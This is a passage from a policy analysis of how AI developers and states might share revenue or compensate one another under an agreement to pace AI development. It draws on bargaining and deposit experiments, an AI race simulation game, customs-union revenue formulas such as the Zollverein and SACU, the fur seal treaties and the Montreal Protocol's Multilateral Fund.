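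In the three-lab example, Lab A would do better alone than with an equal share. If the smaller labs insisted on equality, A might prefer a pact with just one of them, and the other would keep racing. The rule from the coalition models avoids this by first giving each member what it could get by leaving. *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision* (McGinty, Milam and Gelves, 2012) tested an optimal allocation rule in the laboratory. People who readily share with a player that adds nothing may resent a rule that gives larger shares to members with more to gain by leaving.

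The bargaining procedure also matters. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compared two procedures that should both lead to the Shapley value on average. Players who made offers were better at reaching an efficient agreement. When players stated demands instead, the division reflected their power more closely, provided that everyone joined. Negotiators who mainly want every developer to sign might therefore start from offers, while a leading developer that wants the division to reflect its power would have reason to prefer demands.

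### Joining, complying and paying deposits

The treaty models predict that few countries will join an agreement that demands a lot of them. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* similarly found in the laboratory that few players joined when members had to take full account of the benefits to one another, and the group gained little. Players were more willing to join when members negotiated the contribution and settled on the lowest common denominator, though some still stayed out.

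In a later climate experiment, participants could vote on pledges, and some groups also faced fines or judged each other's conduct. Most participants joined and kept their pledges but pledged too little, a pattern that the White House accord also fits.

Enforcement can reduce contributions to a public good if the members have to pay for it. McEvoy (2008) let coalition members break their commitments and required them to finance their own enforcement. Their contributions fell, partly because many members broke their commitments and partly because a coalition now needed more members to be worth joining. Contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everybody joined. Under the 2026 proposals, AI companies would similarly pay for their own auditors, and this cost could discourage some from joining.

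Deposits are a cheaper form of enforcement. In Cherry and McEvoy (2013), *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing how much to contribute. If enough of them joined, those who kept their commitments got the deposit back. If too few joined, everyone got it back at once and could choose whether to contribute. The deposits achieved nearly full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to take part. They helped far less, and sometimes did harm, when it required only some of the players.

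For frontier AI, this would favour an agreement that takes effect only when every important developer has signed and paid its deposit. But even a small developer could then hold out for a high price. An agreement among only the willing companies would be easier to start, but the experiment gives less reason to expect deposits to sustain it.

*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits remained highly effective when the benefits of cooperation were uncertain. Deposits worked even when they were too small to deter a purely selfish member. For example, such a member would give up a deposit of 2 to gain 5 by breaking its word, because it would still come out 3 ahead. Cherry and McEvoy think that paying the deposit helps the players coordinate, presumably because each can see that the others have put money down. The result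 for small deposits is encouraging, because an AI leader could deposit very little compared with the prize.

### Unequal wealth and a shared threat

Another group of experiments uses the collective-risk game described in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*. Players contribute to a common fund over several rounds, and they risk losing the money they kept unless the fund reaches a target. Each player would like the others to pay, but all share that risk if the group fails.

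When players have unequal resources, it is hard to predict who will pay. The poor might leave it to the rich, who can afford it, but the poor also have a reason to contribute because they risk as much as anyone else in a catastrophe. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an unfair division of the effort.

Richer members pay more in some settings. In an experiment on choosing and funding a common project, people who were wealthier or gained more from the project contributed more, which largely offset those differences. Participants accepted this division because it was obvious and others expected it, even if they did not think it fair. But the groups were also guided by the preferences of wealthier members when deciding which project to fund. A leading AI developer might agree to pay the most in return for the design it prefers, such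 as a common limit on development speed that preserves its lead.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups facing a shared threat did better when their members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

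The collective-risk game leaves out the rivalry between AI developers, because a player who contributes nothing takes nothing from the others.

### AI race simulation games

Simulation games can include this kind of rivalry, though they are not controlled experiments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chose two policy actions and allocated its research effort, and it could keep either choice secret. A facilitator decided the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

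The parties agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, and the cheater was a team with a lot of research capacity, which fits the commitment problem.

In quite a few games, the runner-up also used cyber or military force to stop the front-runner from reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitators think a trailing state would feel justified in doing this, because without a treaty it could see a rival's victory as a threat to its existence. They came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that every government, democratic or not, will keep its autonomy. This guarantee may matter more to a trailing state than any share of AI revenue.

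The facilitators are much less sure how to make the winner keep such a promise. They imagine that China promises to let Western states build their own systems and then develops the technology first, and they ask what would stop it from breaking that promise. They propose building safeguards into the AI systems and having the parties check them, which would require unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive national security work. Agreements to share benefits face the same difficulty.

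Deals within a country were easier. American companies often agreed to develop autonomous weapons for their government in exchange for resources or favourable policy. These deals were effectively side payments, and both sides could carry them out during the game without waiting for anyone to win the race.

Teams commonly stole model weights or research secrets, which made trailing teams stronger than they looked. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A state that can steal the leader's work has a higher disagreement payoff (what it gets if no deal is reached) than it would from its own research alone, so it can ask for more compensation. Better security at the leading lab would reduce the compensation it could ask for.

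Negotiations in the last turns usually failed to satisfy both states, but games often went better when the players paused before the final stage. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Many of these players worked on AI risk or were training to.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of how often real parties would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the conclusions, which are their own impressions rather than the players'. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions took place in Europe or the United States, so people playing the Chinese teams often had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Asking a team in private whether it wants to cheat may also suggest the idea. The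 games are more useful for revealing moves, such as theft and attack, that most of the bargaining models leave out.

### From volunteers to AI developers

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change one disagreement payoff and leave everything else alone, which nobody can do with a handful of companies or two rival states. But no experimenter can offer stakes of billions of dollars. Turning down an unfair offer costs a volunteer little, while a company that did the same could cost its shareholders a fortune. Companies would therefore probably respond more to bargaining strength than the volunteers did. Heads of government may behave more like the volunteers, because voters can punish a leader for a deal that looks humiliating even if it makes the country better off.

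The experimenter also guarantees that everyone gets paid. No player can become powerful enough to seize the deposits or refuse to share the winnings, so these experiments leave out the hardest part of the commitment problem. The bargaining failures are more troubling, because players often failed to reach a good deal even when they had no reason to doubt they would be paid.

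## Customs unions: how unequal states have shared revenue

Some groups of unequal states have paid one another out of a common fund for decades, with no experimenter to guarantee the money. The clearest cases are customs unions, whose members trade with one another tariff-free and charge the same tariffs on goods from everywhere else. In a free trade area, by contrast, each member keeps its own tariffs on outsiders' goods.

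Members of a customs union have to decide how to share the revenue from their common tariff. An importer might land cars in one member's port, pay duty there, and then sell them across an open border to a buyer in another member. If each government kept what it collected, the countries with ports would keep duties that their landlocked neighbours' citizens had in effect paid. Tracing every shipment to its final buyer would bring back the border checks that the union removed. Members therefore often put the duties into a revenue pool, which they divide by an agreed formula. The European Union mostly avoids having to set shares by spending the money through its own budget.

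### Transfers that leave no member worse off

Economists long worried that a customs union might make some of its members poorer. Kemp and Wan (1976), in *An elementary proposition concerning the formation of customs unions*, proved that any group of countries can avoid this if it chooses the right tariff and the right transfers. The argument has four steps:

1. Add up everything that the future members buy from outsiders and sell to them.
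2. Choose the common tariff that keeps those totals the same once the union exists. Outsiders then trade as much as before at the same prices, so they lose nothing.
3. Remove the tariffs between members. Each good now has a single price throughout the union, and more of it goes to the members that value it most.
4. Transfer money between members until each can afford what it consumed before. The union has at least as many goods as before, so this is always possible, and anything left over is a gain.

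*An Elementary Tariff Reform for a Free Trade Area* adds that countries could repeat the procedure, with each union absorbing more members.

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B import all their steel at a world price of 5 per tonne. A charges a tariff of 7, so its buyers pay 12 and import 40 tonnes. B charges 3, so its buyers pay 8 and import 60. Each country imports 5 fewer tonnes for every increase of 1 in the price. If they adopt a common tariff of 5, the price becomes 10 in both countries, and each imports 50 tonnes. Outsiders still sell them a total of 100 tonnes at 5 per tonne.

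If each country keeps the duty on its own imports, A gains 60 from the union and B loses 40, mainly because steel has become more expensive in B. Together they gain 20, but B will refuse to join unless A pays it at least 40.

The theorem shows that suitable transfers exist without fixing their size. Grinols (1981), in *An extension of the Kemp-Wan theorem on the formation of customs unions*, supplied a rule for computing them. As Kowalczyk and Riezman (2007) describe it, each member's transfer equals its terms-of-trade effect, which is the change in the cost of its old trade at the new prices:

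Payment to member i = Σ (new price − old price) × old net imports of member i

The sum covers every good, and exports count as negative imports. The old price of steel is 5, even though A's buyers paid 12, because the other 7 was a tariff that went to A's own treasury, so the country as a whole paid only 5. The new price is 10, because the duty now goes into the pool. The difference is 5 per tonne, so A's old imports of 40 tonnes entitle it to 200, and B's 60 tonnes entitle it to 300.

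| | Country A | Country B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff revenue before the union | 280 | 180 | 460 |
| Payment from the pool under Grinols's rule | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Change in revenue | −80 | +120 | +40 |
| Gain or loss to steel buyers | +90 | −110 | −20 |
| Net gain | +10 | +10 | +20 |

The payments use up exactly the 500 that the common tariff raises, because total imports have not changed. The gains happen to be equal with these numbers, but the rule guarantees only that no member loses. The rule's great practical advantage is that payments depend on past imports, which no member can now change to get more money.

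The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that outsiders leave their own tariffs unchanged. Richardson (1995), in *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem*, gave an example in which outsiders set the tariffs that suit them best against the union, and the members cannot gain. Kemp and Shimomura (2001), in *A Second Elementary Proposition Concerning the Formation of Customs Unions*, replied that the result still holds when some outsiders set tariffs this way.

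Kowalczyk and Riezman note that countries of similar size might reach worldwide free trade without transfers, but a large country may do better in a tariff war than under free trade, because its own tariff lowers the prices it pays abroad. Riezman found in 1985 that free trade is generally not in the core when countries can form customs unions and cannot pay each other, but it is in the core with transfers of the kind Grinols described. Payments therefore matter most when the parties differ most, as in the models of environmental treaties.

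### The Zollverein: shares by population

*A novel institution* (Ploeckl, 2020) calls the German Zollverein of 1834 the first international customs union. Prussia was by far its most powerful member. The union divided tariff revenue by population, regardless of where the goods had entered or who had bought them, so a census could settle each state's share.

The smaller states benefited from this at first, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 23478120 Customs citizens promoted Germany's industrialization*. A small state has a long border for its size, so guarding its own customs frontier could use up much of the revenue it collected. *Man and not nature initiates, but nature in large measure controls* simulates the revenue each state could expect from its options and concludes that every state acted to maximise its revenue. The simulations also fit the dates when Bavaria, Württemberg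 and the two Hessian states made their choices.

Prussia negotiated with the other German states in sequence rather than at a single conference. In *The Zollverein and the formation of a customs union*, Ploeckl explains this choice with a bargaining model. Each time a state joined, those still outside lost revenue and influence over trade policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two small states each get 10 if neither joins, and that either gets only 7 if the other joins without it. If Prussia negotiates with both at once and one refusal ends the talks, each can insist on 10. If Prussia first signs up one of them for 10, the other will accept anything above 7. Ploeckl adds that a customs union hurt outsiders more than looser arrangements would have, which let Prussia extract larger concessions.

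Outsiders to a climate treaty or a pacing agreement instead gain from the members' restraint, so the last to join can ask for the most. A leading AI developer could copy Prussia only if membership also brought something outsiders badly needed, such as chips or access to a large market.

Some states could still negotiate more than their population share. Hanover lay between Prussia and the North Sea, and its low tariffs brought in good revenue per head. When it joined the customs union in the 1850s, it obtained a premium of up to three-quarters over its population share. Hanover would not have joined under a strict rule of equal shares per head.

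Prussia gave up revenue but kept a good deal of control. The members negotiated tariffs at regular conferences, and heise online reports that the Prussian tariff prevailed. The treaties also ran for fixed terms, and in the 1860s Prussia refused to renew them unless the others accepted its new trade treaty with France. By then the others depended on the union too much to leave. An expiry date can therefore force weaker members to renegotiate when they have fewer alternatives than when they joined.

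### Southern Africa: from fixed shares to a three-part formula

The Southern African Customs Union (SACU), which dates from 1910, is the oldest customs union still operating. Its members are South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini (formerly Swaziland), Lesotho and Namibia. South Africa produces 91 per cent of their combined output, which makes SACU more unequal than almost any group of frontier AI developers would be.

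The Southern African Customs Union has used three rules for sharing revenue. The first, set in the 1910 agreement, fixed each member's percentage based on past trade. South Africa received nearly 99 per cent, and the other three members at the time shared a little over 1 per cent. The rule was simple, but it adjusted little for growth, and the percentages changed only slightly for more than half a century.

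The 1969 agreement based each small member's share of the revenue on its imports and its trade in goods subject to excise, a tax on products such as alcohol and tobacco wherever they are made. It then multiplied the result by 1.42, so a country responsible for 2 per cent of this trade would receive 2.84 per cent of the revenue. The extra 42 per cent compensated small members for paying more for protected South African goods, losing industry to South Africa, and giving up control over tariffs.

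Under this arrangement, only the small members' shares were calculated, and South Africa received whatever was left, as DIRCO's *Southern African Customs Union (SACU)* explains. South Africa therefore bore the whole risk. A later amendment guaranteed the small members a minimum rate of return on their trade, even if tariffs fell. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Time to pull the plug on SACU?*, payments could in principle have exceeded the entire pool, and the South African government that took office in 1994 soon sought a new formula.

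The members agreed on one in 2002 and, as tralac's *Revenue sharing in the Southern African Customs Union (SACU)* records, first applied it in December 2004. It splits the pool into three parts:

- **Customs duties** go to members in proportion to their imports from one another. SACU's *Revenue Sharing Formula*, an annex to the agreement, measures these by their value at the border, including freight and insurance.
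- **Excise duties**, or 85 per cent of them, go to members in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP), according to SACU's *Trade Facilitation and Revenue Management*.
- **The development component** is the remaining 15 per cent of excise. It favours members with a lower GDP per person, but only slightly, so each gets roughly a fifth.

Most of the redistribution comes from the first part. The small countries buy much more from South Africa than it buys from them, so they receive most of the customs duty. The Institute for Security Studies observes that the new formula removed the risk of paying out more than the pool held but increased the small members' share.

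### One year's allocation

The table applies the formula to trade, GDP and population figures for 2024 from SACU (2026). The pool is the R143.3 billion that the members collected in 2024/25, according to the South African Revenue Service (SARS). The mix of customs and excise duties varies from year to year, so the table assumes customs duties make up 60 per cent of the pool.

| | Share of imports within SACU | Share of GDP | Share of the pool | Amount (R billion) |
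|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 33.9% | 4.4% | 23.0% | 33.0 |
| Eswatini | 11.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 11.8 |
| Lesotho | 9.5% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 10.2 |
| Namibia | 21.0% | 3.0% | 14.8% | 21.2 |
| South Africa | 24.4% | 91.0% | 46.8% | 67.0 |

For Botswana, the calculation is 0.339 × 60 for customs, 0.044 × 34 for the main part of excise, and a fifth of the 6 in the development component. That comes to 23 out of every 100 rand.

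SARS reports that South Africa received 47.5 per cent in 2024/25 and the other four members received 52.5 per cent, or R89.8 billion. These shares closely match the table partly by luck, because the real payments use older trade data and include corrections for past years. Members received R171.3 billion in total, much more than the pool collected, because of those corrections and because the payments are based on forecasts.

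South Africa collected 97.1 per cent of the pool that year. That share makes it look more generous than it is, because it includes duty charged at South African ports on goods bound for its neighbours. But the small members would get far less under most other obvious rules for dividing the pool.

| Rule applied to the R171.3 billion | Four small members' share | Amount (R billion) |
|---|---|---|
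| Each keeps what it collects | 2.9% | 5.0 |
| By GDP | 9.0% | 15.4 |
| By population, as in the Zollverein | 11.9% | 20.4 |
| 2002 formula, as paid | 52.5% | 89.8 |
| Equal shares for each country | 80.0% | 137.0 |

The choice of rule is worth tens of billions of rand a year, though each rule sounds neutral. Negotiators who argue over the wording of a formula have usually already worked out how much money depends on it.

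### What the formula rewards

A formula based on current behaviour also gives members a reason to change that behaviour, and Mashwama (2022) argues in *Southern African Customs Union is in need of reform* that this one gives the small members bad incentives. On the figures above, if Namibia bought less from its partners, perhaps because its own factories had started making the goods, it would lose about 24 cents of customs revenue for every rand of imports it replaced. Grinols's rule would impose no such penalty, because it depends only on trade before the union.

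The members also have to agree on how much they imported from each other. In principle, one member's exports to another are the other's imports, and recorded imports are normally slightly higher because they include freight and insurance. SACU's figures for 2024 show R303.0 billion of exports between members but only R287.2 billion of imports. Timing or definitions may explain some of this gap, but it exceeds 5 per cent of the import figure, which is used to divide the largest part of the pool. Under the annex, members do not adjust past shares if better data turn up after they have submitted their trade data, which prevents prolonged disputes but leaves mistakes uncorrected.

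### How exposed the small members are

The payments in 2024/25 equalled about 12 per cent of the four small members' combined GDP but only 1.2 per cent of South Africa's. Stopping them would have little effect on South Africa, while its neighbours would lose a large part of their budgets.

Payments vary widely from year to year even when members are not in dispute. They are based on South Africa's forecast of each year's revenue, and members correct the error two years later. The pandemic made the forecasts behind the 2020/21 payments far too high. The South African Reserve Bank's *Unpacking the Southern African Customs Union's common revenue pool distribution* (2024) shows that the small members' receipts fell from R63.4 billion that year to R43.7 billion in 2022/23, when they had to absorb a R14.5 billion correction. Payments rose to R79.8 billion the next year.

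Payments to Lesotho, the poorest member, fell from R9.0 billion in 2020/21 to R5.4 billion in 2022/23, or from about 26 per cent of its GDP to 14 per cent. Any country would struggle to plan spending on schools or hospitals when its revenue can fall this much.

SACU revenues have continued to swing. Eswatini's receipts fell by a fifth in 2025/26, a drop of E2.66 billion in its currency, which is worth the same as the rand. It had set up a stabilisation fund in 2023, but the Eswatini Financial Times' *SACU revenue declines by 20.4%, E2.66 billion shortfall in 2025/26* put the balance at E2.47 billion, less than that year's drop. Eswatini's finance minister called SACU revenues "volatile and externally determined", according to the Swazi Daily News' *Eswatini projects E10.4 Bln in SACU receipts*. For 2026/27, South Africa's National Treasury has budgeted R78.4 billion for its neighbours, about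 13 per cent less than they received two years earlier.

SACU's members have discussed reform for years. *Evolution and Development of the SACU Legal Framework* (2016) found that the sharing formula was the main issue, as in earlier reviews. In 2020, ministers acknowledged that they still disagreed about the formula and how to set tariffs, and Creamer Media's *SACU Ministers commit to industrialisation* reports that they chose to concentrate on other matters. At a summit in Cape Town in June 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, again called for faster reform. The progress described in SAnews' *President urges faster SACU reforms* (2026) was mainly in joint industrial projects, such as fertiliser and battery production.

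The formula has lasted because any change that helps one member takes money from another, and the small members could not easily replace what they lost. AI developers should probably expect their first formula to last much longer than they intend, so there is a case for including a review date or an automatic adjustment.

### Fixed percentages in Eurasia and a failed bargain in East Africa

The Eurasian Economic Union, which Russia formed with Belarus and Kazakhstan and which Armenia and Kyrgyzstan later joined, uses a rule similar to SACU's of 1910. Its treaty assigns each member a fixed percentage of import duties. Russia gets about 85 per cent, Kazakhstan 7, Belarus 5, Kyrgyzstan 2 and Armenia 1. The members' treasuries send one another their shares every working day, so no member holds a large sum that belongs to the others.

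Fixed percentages give member states no reason to distort their trade or statistics. They also leave no shares to calculate, which suits governments that distrust each other's figures. But they go out of date whenever the members' economies change, and altering them requires every member's consent.

The union pools import duties but not the export duties on oil, which were long a major source of income for the Russian state. Members can therefore appear to share revenue generously and still keep the most valuable revenue. A leading AI developer could do the same by pooling its income from chatbot subscriptions while keeping the profits it made by using its best models internally.

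In East Africa, compensation failed to hold a union together. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania inherited a common market from British rule, and most of the new factories went to Kenya. In the early 1960s they tried a pool that took part of customs revenue and company taxes and divided some of it equally among them. Kenya paid in the most, so Uganda and Tanzania came out ahead, but the sums were too small to make up for the industry they thought they were losing.

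The treaty that founded the East African Community in 1967 used other methods. Tanzania and Uganda could tax some manufactured goods from Kenya to protect their own young industries, and a new development bank was to put more than three-quarters of its investment into those two countries. The Community still collapsed in 1977.

Money was only part of the reason the first East African Community collapsed. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Tanzania's president refused to sit with him in the body meant to settle disputes. Kenya and Tanzania were also pursuing opposite economic policies. Still, the three countries' 1999 treaty founding a new Community named the unequal sharing of benefits as one cause of the earlier failure. Tanzania and Uganda had wanted factories, and a modest transfer from Kenya was a poor substitute. A trailing AI developer that wants to build frontier models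 may likewise find payments a poor substitute.

### Why large members paid and small ones accepted

The usual explanation for the large members' payments is that they gain access to markets, and in SACU this benefit is substantial. South Africa sold goods worth R207.6 billion to the other members in 2024 and bought R70.0 billion worth from them. Part of its transfer refunds the extra that those members pay for goods the common tariff protects from foreign competition.

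But market access alone probably cannot explain a payment of this size. If the small members had received only their share by GDP in 2024/25, South Africa would have saved about R74 billion, or 36 per cent of its sales to them. To cover that, protection would have to add profit worth more than a third of those sales. South Africa must be getting something else as well, or be unable to get out of a formula that has become too expensive.

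A large member may pay smaller ones in return for control over policy. For most of SACU's history, South Africa in effect set everyone's tariffs to suit its own industries. The 2002 agreement introduced joint decisions, but the ministers' disagreement in 2020 suggests that members still value this control. If large members do pay for control, the leading AI developer should have to pay others less for a pacing agreement when it gives them a real say over the limits, and more when it wants to set them alone.

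The paying state may also gain security, which is harder to measure. Prussia's territory lay in two separate blocks, and bringing in Hesse-Kassel joined them into one economic area. South Africa agreed to the generous 1969 formula when apartheid was isolating it abroad and it needed quiet neighbours. Today it has an interest in keeping four nearby governments solvent. Such motives make a payer more dependable than purely commercial ones would, because the payer would suffer directly if the recipient collapsed. States might have similar reasons to pay each other under an AI agreement, but a company would usually welcome a rival's failure.

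Small states usually had poor alternatives to joining a customs union. Lesotho lies entirely inside South Africa, and a German state that stayed out of the Zollverein faced Prussian customs posts on its border. SACU's small members still obtained far better terms than their size would suggest, although their poor alternatives should have made them willing to join for little money. Bargaining power may explain this less than the fact that a sum large enough to transform Lesotho's budget is a small expense for South Africa.

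### Whether AI developers could create a pool

A customs union can raise revenue easily because goods pass through a port or a border post, where an official values them and the importer pays before collecting them. AI developers have no such place, since each sells to its own customers and collects its own income. A revenue pool would exist only if the members decided to create it, and they would first have to agree on what to count.

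Sales, the obvious base, are easy to disguise because a company that includes an AI model in an office package or a search engine can choose how much of the price to call AI income. SACU's members cannot fully reconcile their figures even for goods trucked across a border, and a model's contribution to a bundled product is much harder to observe.

Computing capacity is closer to goods crossing a border, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the chips have to be physically delivered. Members could charge a levy on each chip sold or on each unit of computing used for training. A chip levy would miss chips that a country makes for itself and does not report, so it would work better among companies with the same suppliers than between the United States and China.

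Grinols's rule suggests a way to return the money. Suppose developers froze their total training compute at last year's level, charged a levy on every unit, and returned the proceeds in proportion to each developer's use last year. A developer that used the same amount as last year would get back exactly what it paid. One that wanted more compute would in effect pay another to use less. Buying chips now would not increase a developer's refund, because refunds would depend on last year's use, provided that nobody had anticipated the scheme.

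This would protect each developer against losing what it had last year. But a trailing developer compares the agreement with how it expected to do without one. If it had planned to triple its computing capacity, a refund based on last year's use would compensate it as if it would always trail. Kemp and Wan could use the situation before the union as their baseline because they assumed that it would otherwise continue. In AI, the developers' positions are already changing, and the parties disagree about how they would change without an agreement.

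A rule like SACU's, which bases shares on current purchases from other members, might pay trailing AI developers according to how much they used the leader's models. They would then have less reason to build their own, just as Namibia has less reason to replace South African goods. That could help a pacing agreement by slowing them down. But it would also leave them dependent on the leader, and by the time they wanted to renegotiate, they might have no models of their own to fall back on.

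SACU offers some encouragement about the commitment problem. Although South Africa administers the pool and is much stronger than the recipients, it has paid them for generations. But the payments are modest, at about 3.6 per cent of its 2026/27 budget revenue before it deducts them, and South Africa's neighbours will stay the same. A developer that won the AI race, by contrast, might owe a large part of its gains to rivals it no longer needed.

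## Treaties that paid for restraint or pooled a technology

Payments from the Southern African Customs Union (SACU) persuade small countries to accept a tariff that mostly suits South Africa, and any importer can see whether those countries charge it. A pacing agreement would have to pay developers to stop doing something that they could still do and might resume in secret. States have paid one another to stop hunting seals at sea, making ozone-depleting chemicals and producing plutonium. The United States also shared a satellite system that it could have built alone.

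### Fur seals: a share of the catch

North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired when it bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. Hunters on the islands could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. Crews hunting at sea, mostly Canadian and later Japanese, could not select males, so they killed many females, and many of the seals they shot sank before anyone could recover them. Ending the hunt at sea would therefore yield more skins in total, and part of the gain could go to the countries whose crews stopped.

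The United States first tried to get this restraint without paying. It began seizing Canadian ships in the Bering Sea in 1886, but in 1893 an international tribunal ruled that it had no right to protect seals in the open ocean. In 1897 the United States signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* with Japan and Russia. The treaty failed because it could not take effect without Great Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign policy and refused to join.

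The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (1911) brought in all four powers and banned hunting at sea north of the 30th parallel, except by indigenous people in small canoes without firearms. In return, the United States and Russia each promised 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had a small herd on Robben Island, promised 10 per cent of the skins taken there to each of the other three. The shares were of the gross catch by both number and value, so an owner could not deduct its costs or hand over only its worst skins.

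The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect. It had already agreed to pay Britain that sum in an earlier bilateral treaty (UK Treaty Series, 1911). The payments were advances, which the United States would recover by keeping skins of equal value from Britain's and Japan's later shares.

A guaranteed minimum of 1,000 skins a year protected Canada and Japan when the American catch was small. The table shows what each was due before the United States deducted anything for the advances.

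| American catch | Canada and Japan each receive | United States keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 skins | 4,500 skins | 70% |
| 10,000 skins | 1,500 skins | 70% |
| 4,000 skins | 1,000 skins | 50% |
| 2,000 skins | 1,000 skins | Nothing |
| None, because the United States has banned killing | $10,000 | – |
| None, because the herd is below 100,000 | Nothing | – |

The negotiators clearly anticipated that an owner might stop hunting to avoid sharing its catch. The United States could ban commercial killing to let the herd recover, as Congress did for five years from 1912, but it then owed each partner $10,000 a year. It could recover that money, with 4 per cent interest, from later catches. Russia and Japan could suspend killing freely only for the first five years. After that, they had to take at least 5 per cent of their seals each year, unless the herd was small or young males were scarce.

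To enforce the treaty, any member's navy could seize a ship caught hunting seals and hand it over to its home country for trial. Members could not let seal hunters use their ports or import skins without an official mark from the country that owned the breeding island. Outsiders could still catch seals, but they would have trouble selling the skins because London dominated the trade and the United States was a major market.

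The Pribilof herd had fallen from perhaps two million or more to somewhere between 100,000 and 300,000 by 1911. It had recovered to well over a million by 1940. The pause in killing on the islands contributed, but it could hardly have worked if crews had still been shooting females at sea. Japan withdrew in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many of its fish. The same countries, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place, later signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957), which again shared out the skins and lasted until the 1980s.

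Canada and Japan received a fixed share of the catch, so they would gain if everyone complied and the herd grew, and lose if hunting at sea resumed and the herd shrank. The 20 per cent equity stake in the earlier two-developer example works in much the same way. But the price was low partly because the Canadian industry was already dying, its fleet having shrunk from more than a hundred ships in the early 1890s to a handful by 1911. A trailing AI developer would want far more, because it would be giving up a business that its investors expect to grow enormously.

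### The ozone fund: paying the extra cost of compliance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Factories used CFCs to make refrigerators, foams and aerosols. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, but China and India stayed out. Both expected demand for refrigerators to grow quickly, and they argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage.

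In 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, financed by the richer countries roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992. The arrangement resembled a side payment in coalition theory, because the members had set aside a known sum for the two countries whose absence could have spoiled the agreement.

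The Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. For a factory, the calculation starts with the cost of new equipment and subtracts any part that would expand or modernise the plant beyond what compliance requires. It then adds higher running costs for a limited period and subtracts savings. The Fund reduces the grant in proportion to any share of the factory owned by companies from rich countries. The calculation for a refrigerator factory might look like this, with invented numbers.

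| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment for making foam without CFCs | $1,600,000 |
| Part of that equipment that expands capacity | −$300,000 |
| Extra cost of chemicals over two years | +$300,000 |
| Energy savings over two years | −$100,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,500,000 |
| Reduction for one-fifth foreign ownership | −$300,000 |
| Grant | $1,200,000 |

The word "agreed" matters because factory owners have an incentive to inflate their estimates. An executive committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones decides what to pay after comparing each project's cost per kilogram of chemical eliminated with limits for that industry. To discourage companies from building dirty factories to be paid for cleaning them up, the Fund refused to pay for converting CFC capacity installed after 25 July 1995. Like Grinols's rule for customs unions, this cutoff based payments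 on past facts that nobody could change.

Without such care, payments can encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. The United Nations' carbon market gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste when making one refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the destruction cost, and some factories then appeared to make more of the refrigerant so that they could destroy more of the waste. A scheme that paid AI developers for cancelled training runs would invite similar abuse, because a developer could announce runs it never intended to carry out.

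The Fund follows the least generous of the fairness standards described earlier, compensation for loss. It pays for the new foam equipment, and the factory goes on selling the same refrigerators. This kept the total cost small, at somewhat more than $4 billion over the Fund's first three decades. The approach was possible because working substitutes existed, and AI has no obvious equivalent. A fund could cover the incremental cost of auditors and safety tests in this way, but a trailing developer that agreed to stop training larger models would lose a product that new equipment could not replace.

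In 2016 the members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced earlier refrigerants but strongly warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. By then the Fund was supporting the transition in much of the developing world, and it has now approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million.

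Raising money has become harder. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the 2024–2026 budget at a record $965 million. The treaty's technical panel estimated that 2027–2029 would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. Only $360 million of this is new money, as allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets.

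The leftover money suggests that recipients could not spend the Fund's earlier budgets as fast as planned, so the cut may do less harm than it seems. But the protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised finance. If the money falls far enough short, a country that misses its targets can reasonably blame the donors.

### What the trade restrictions added

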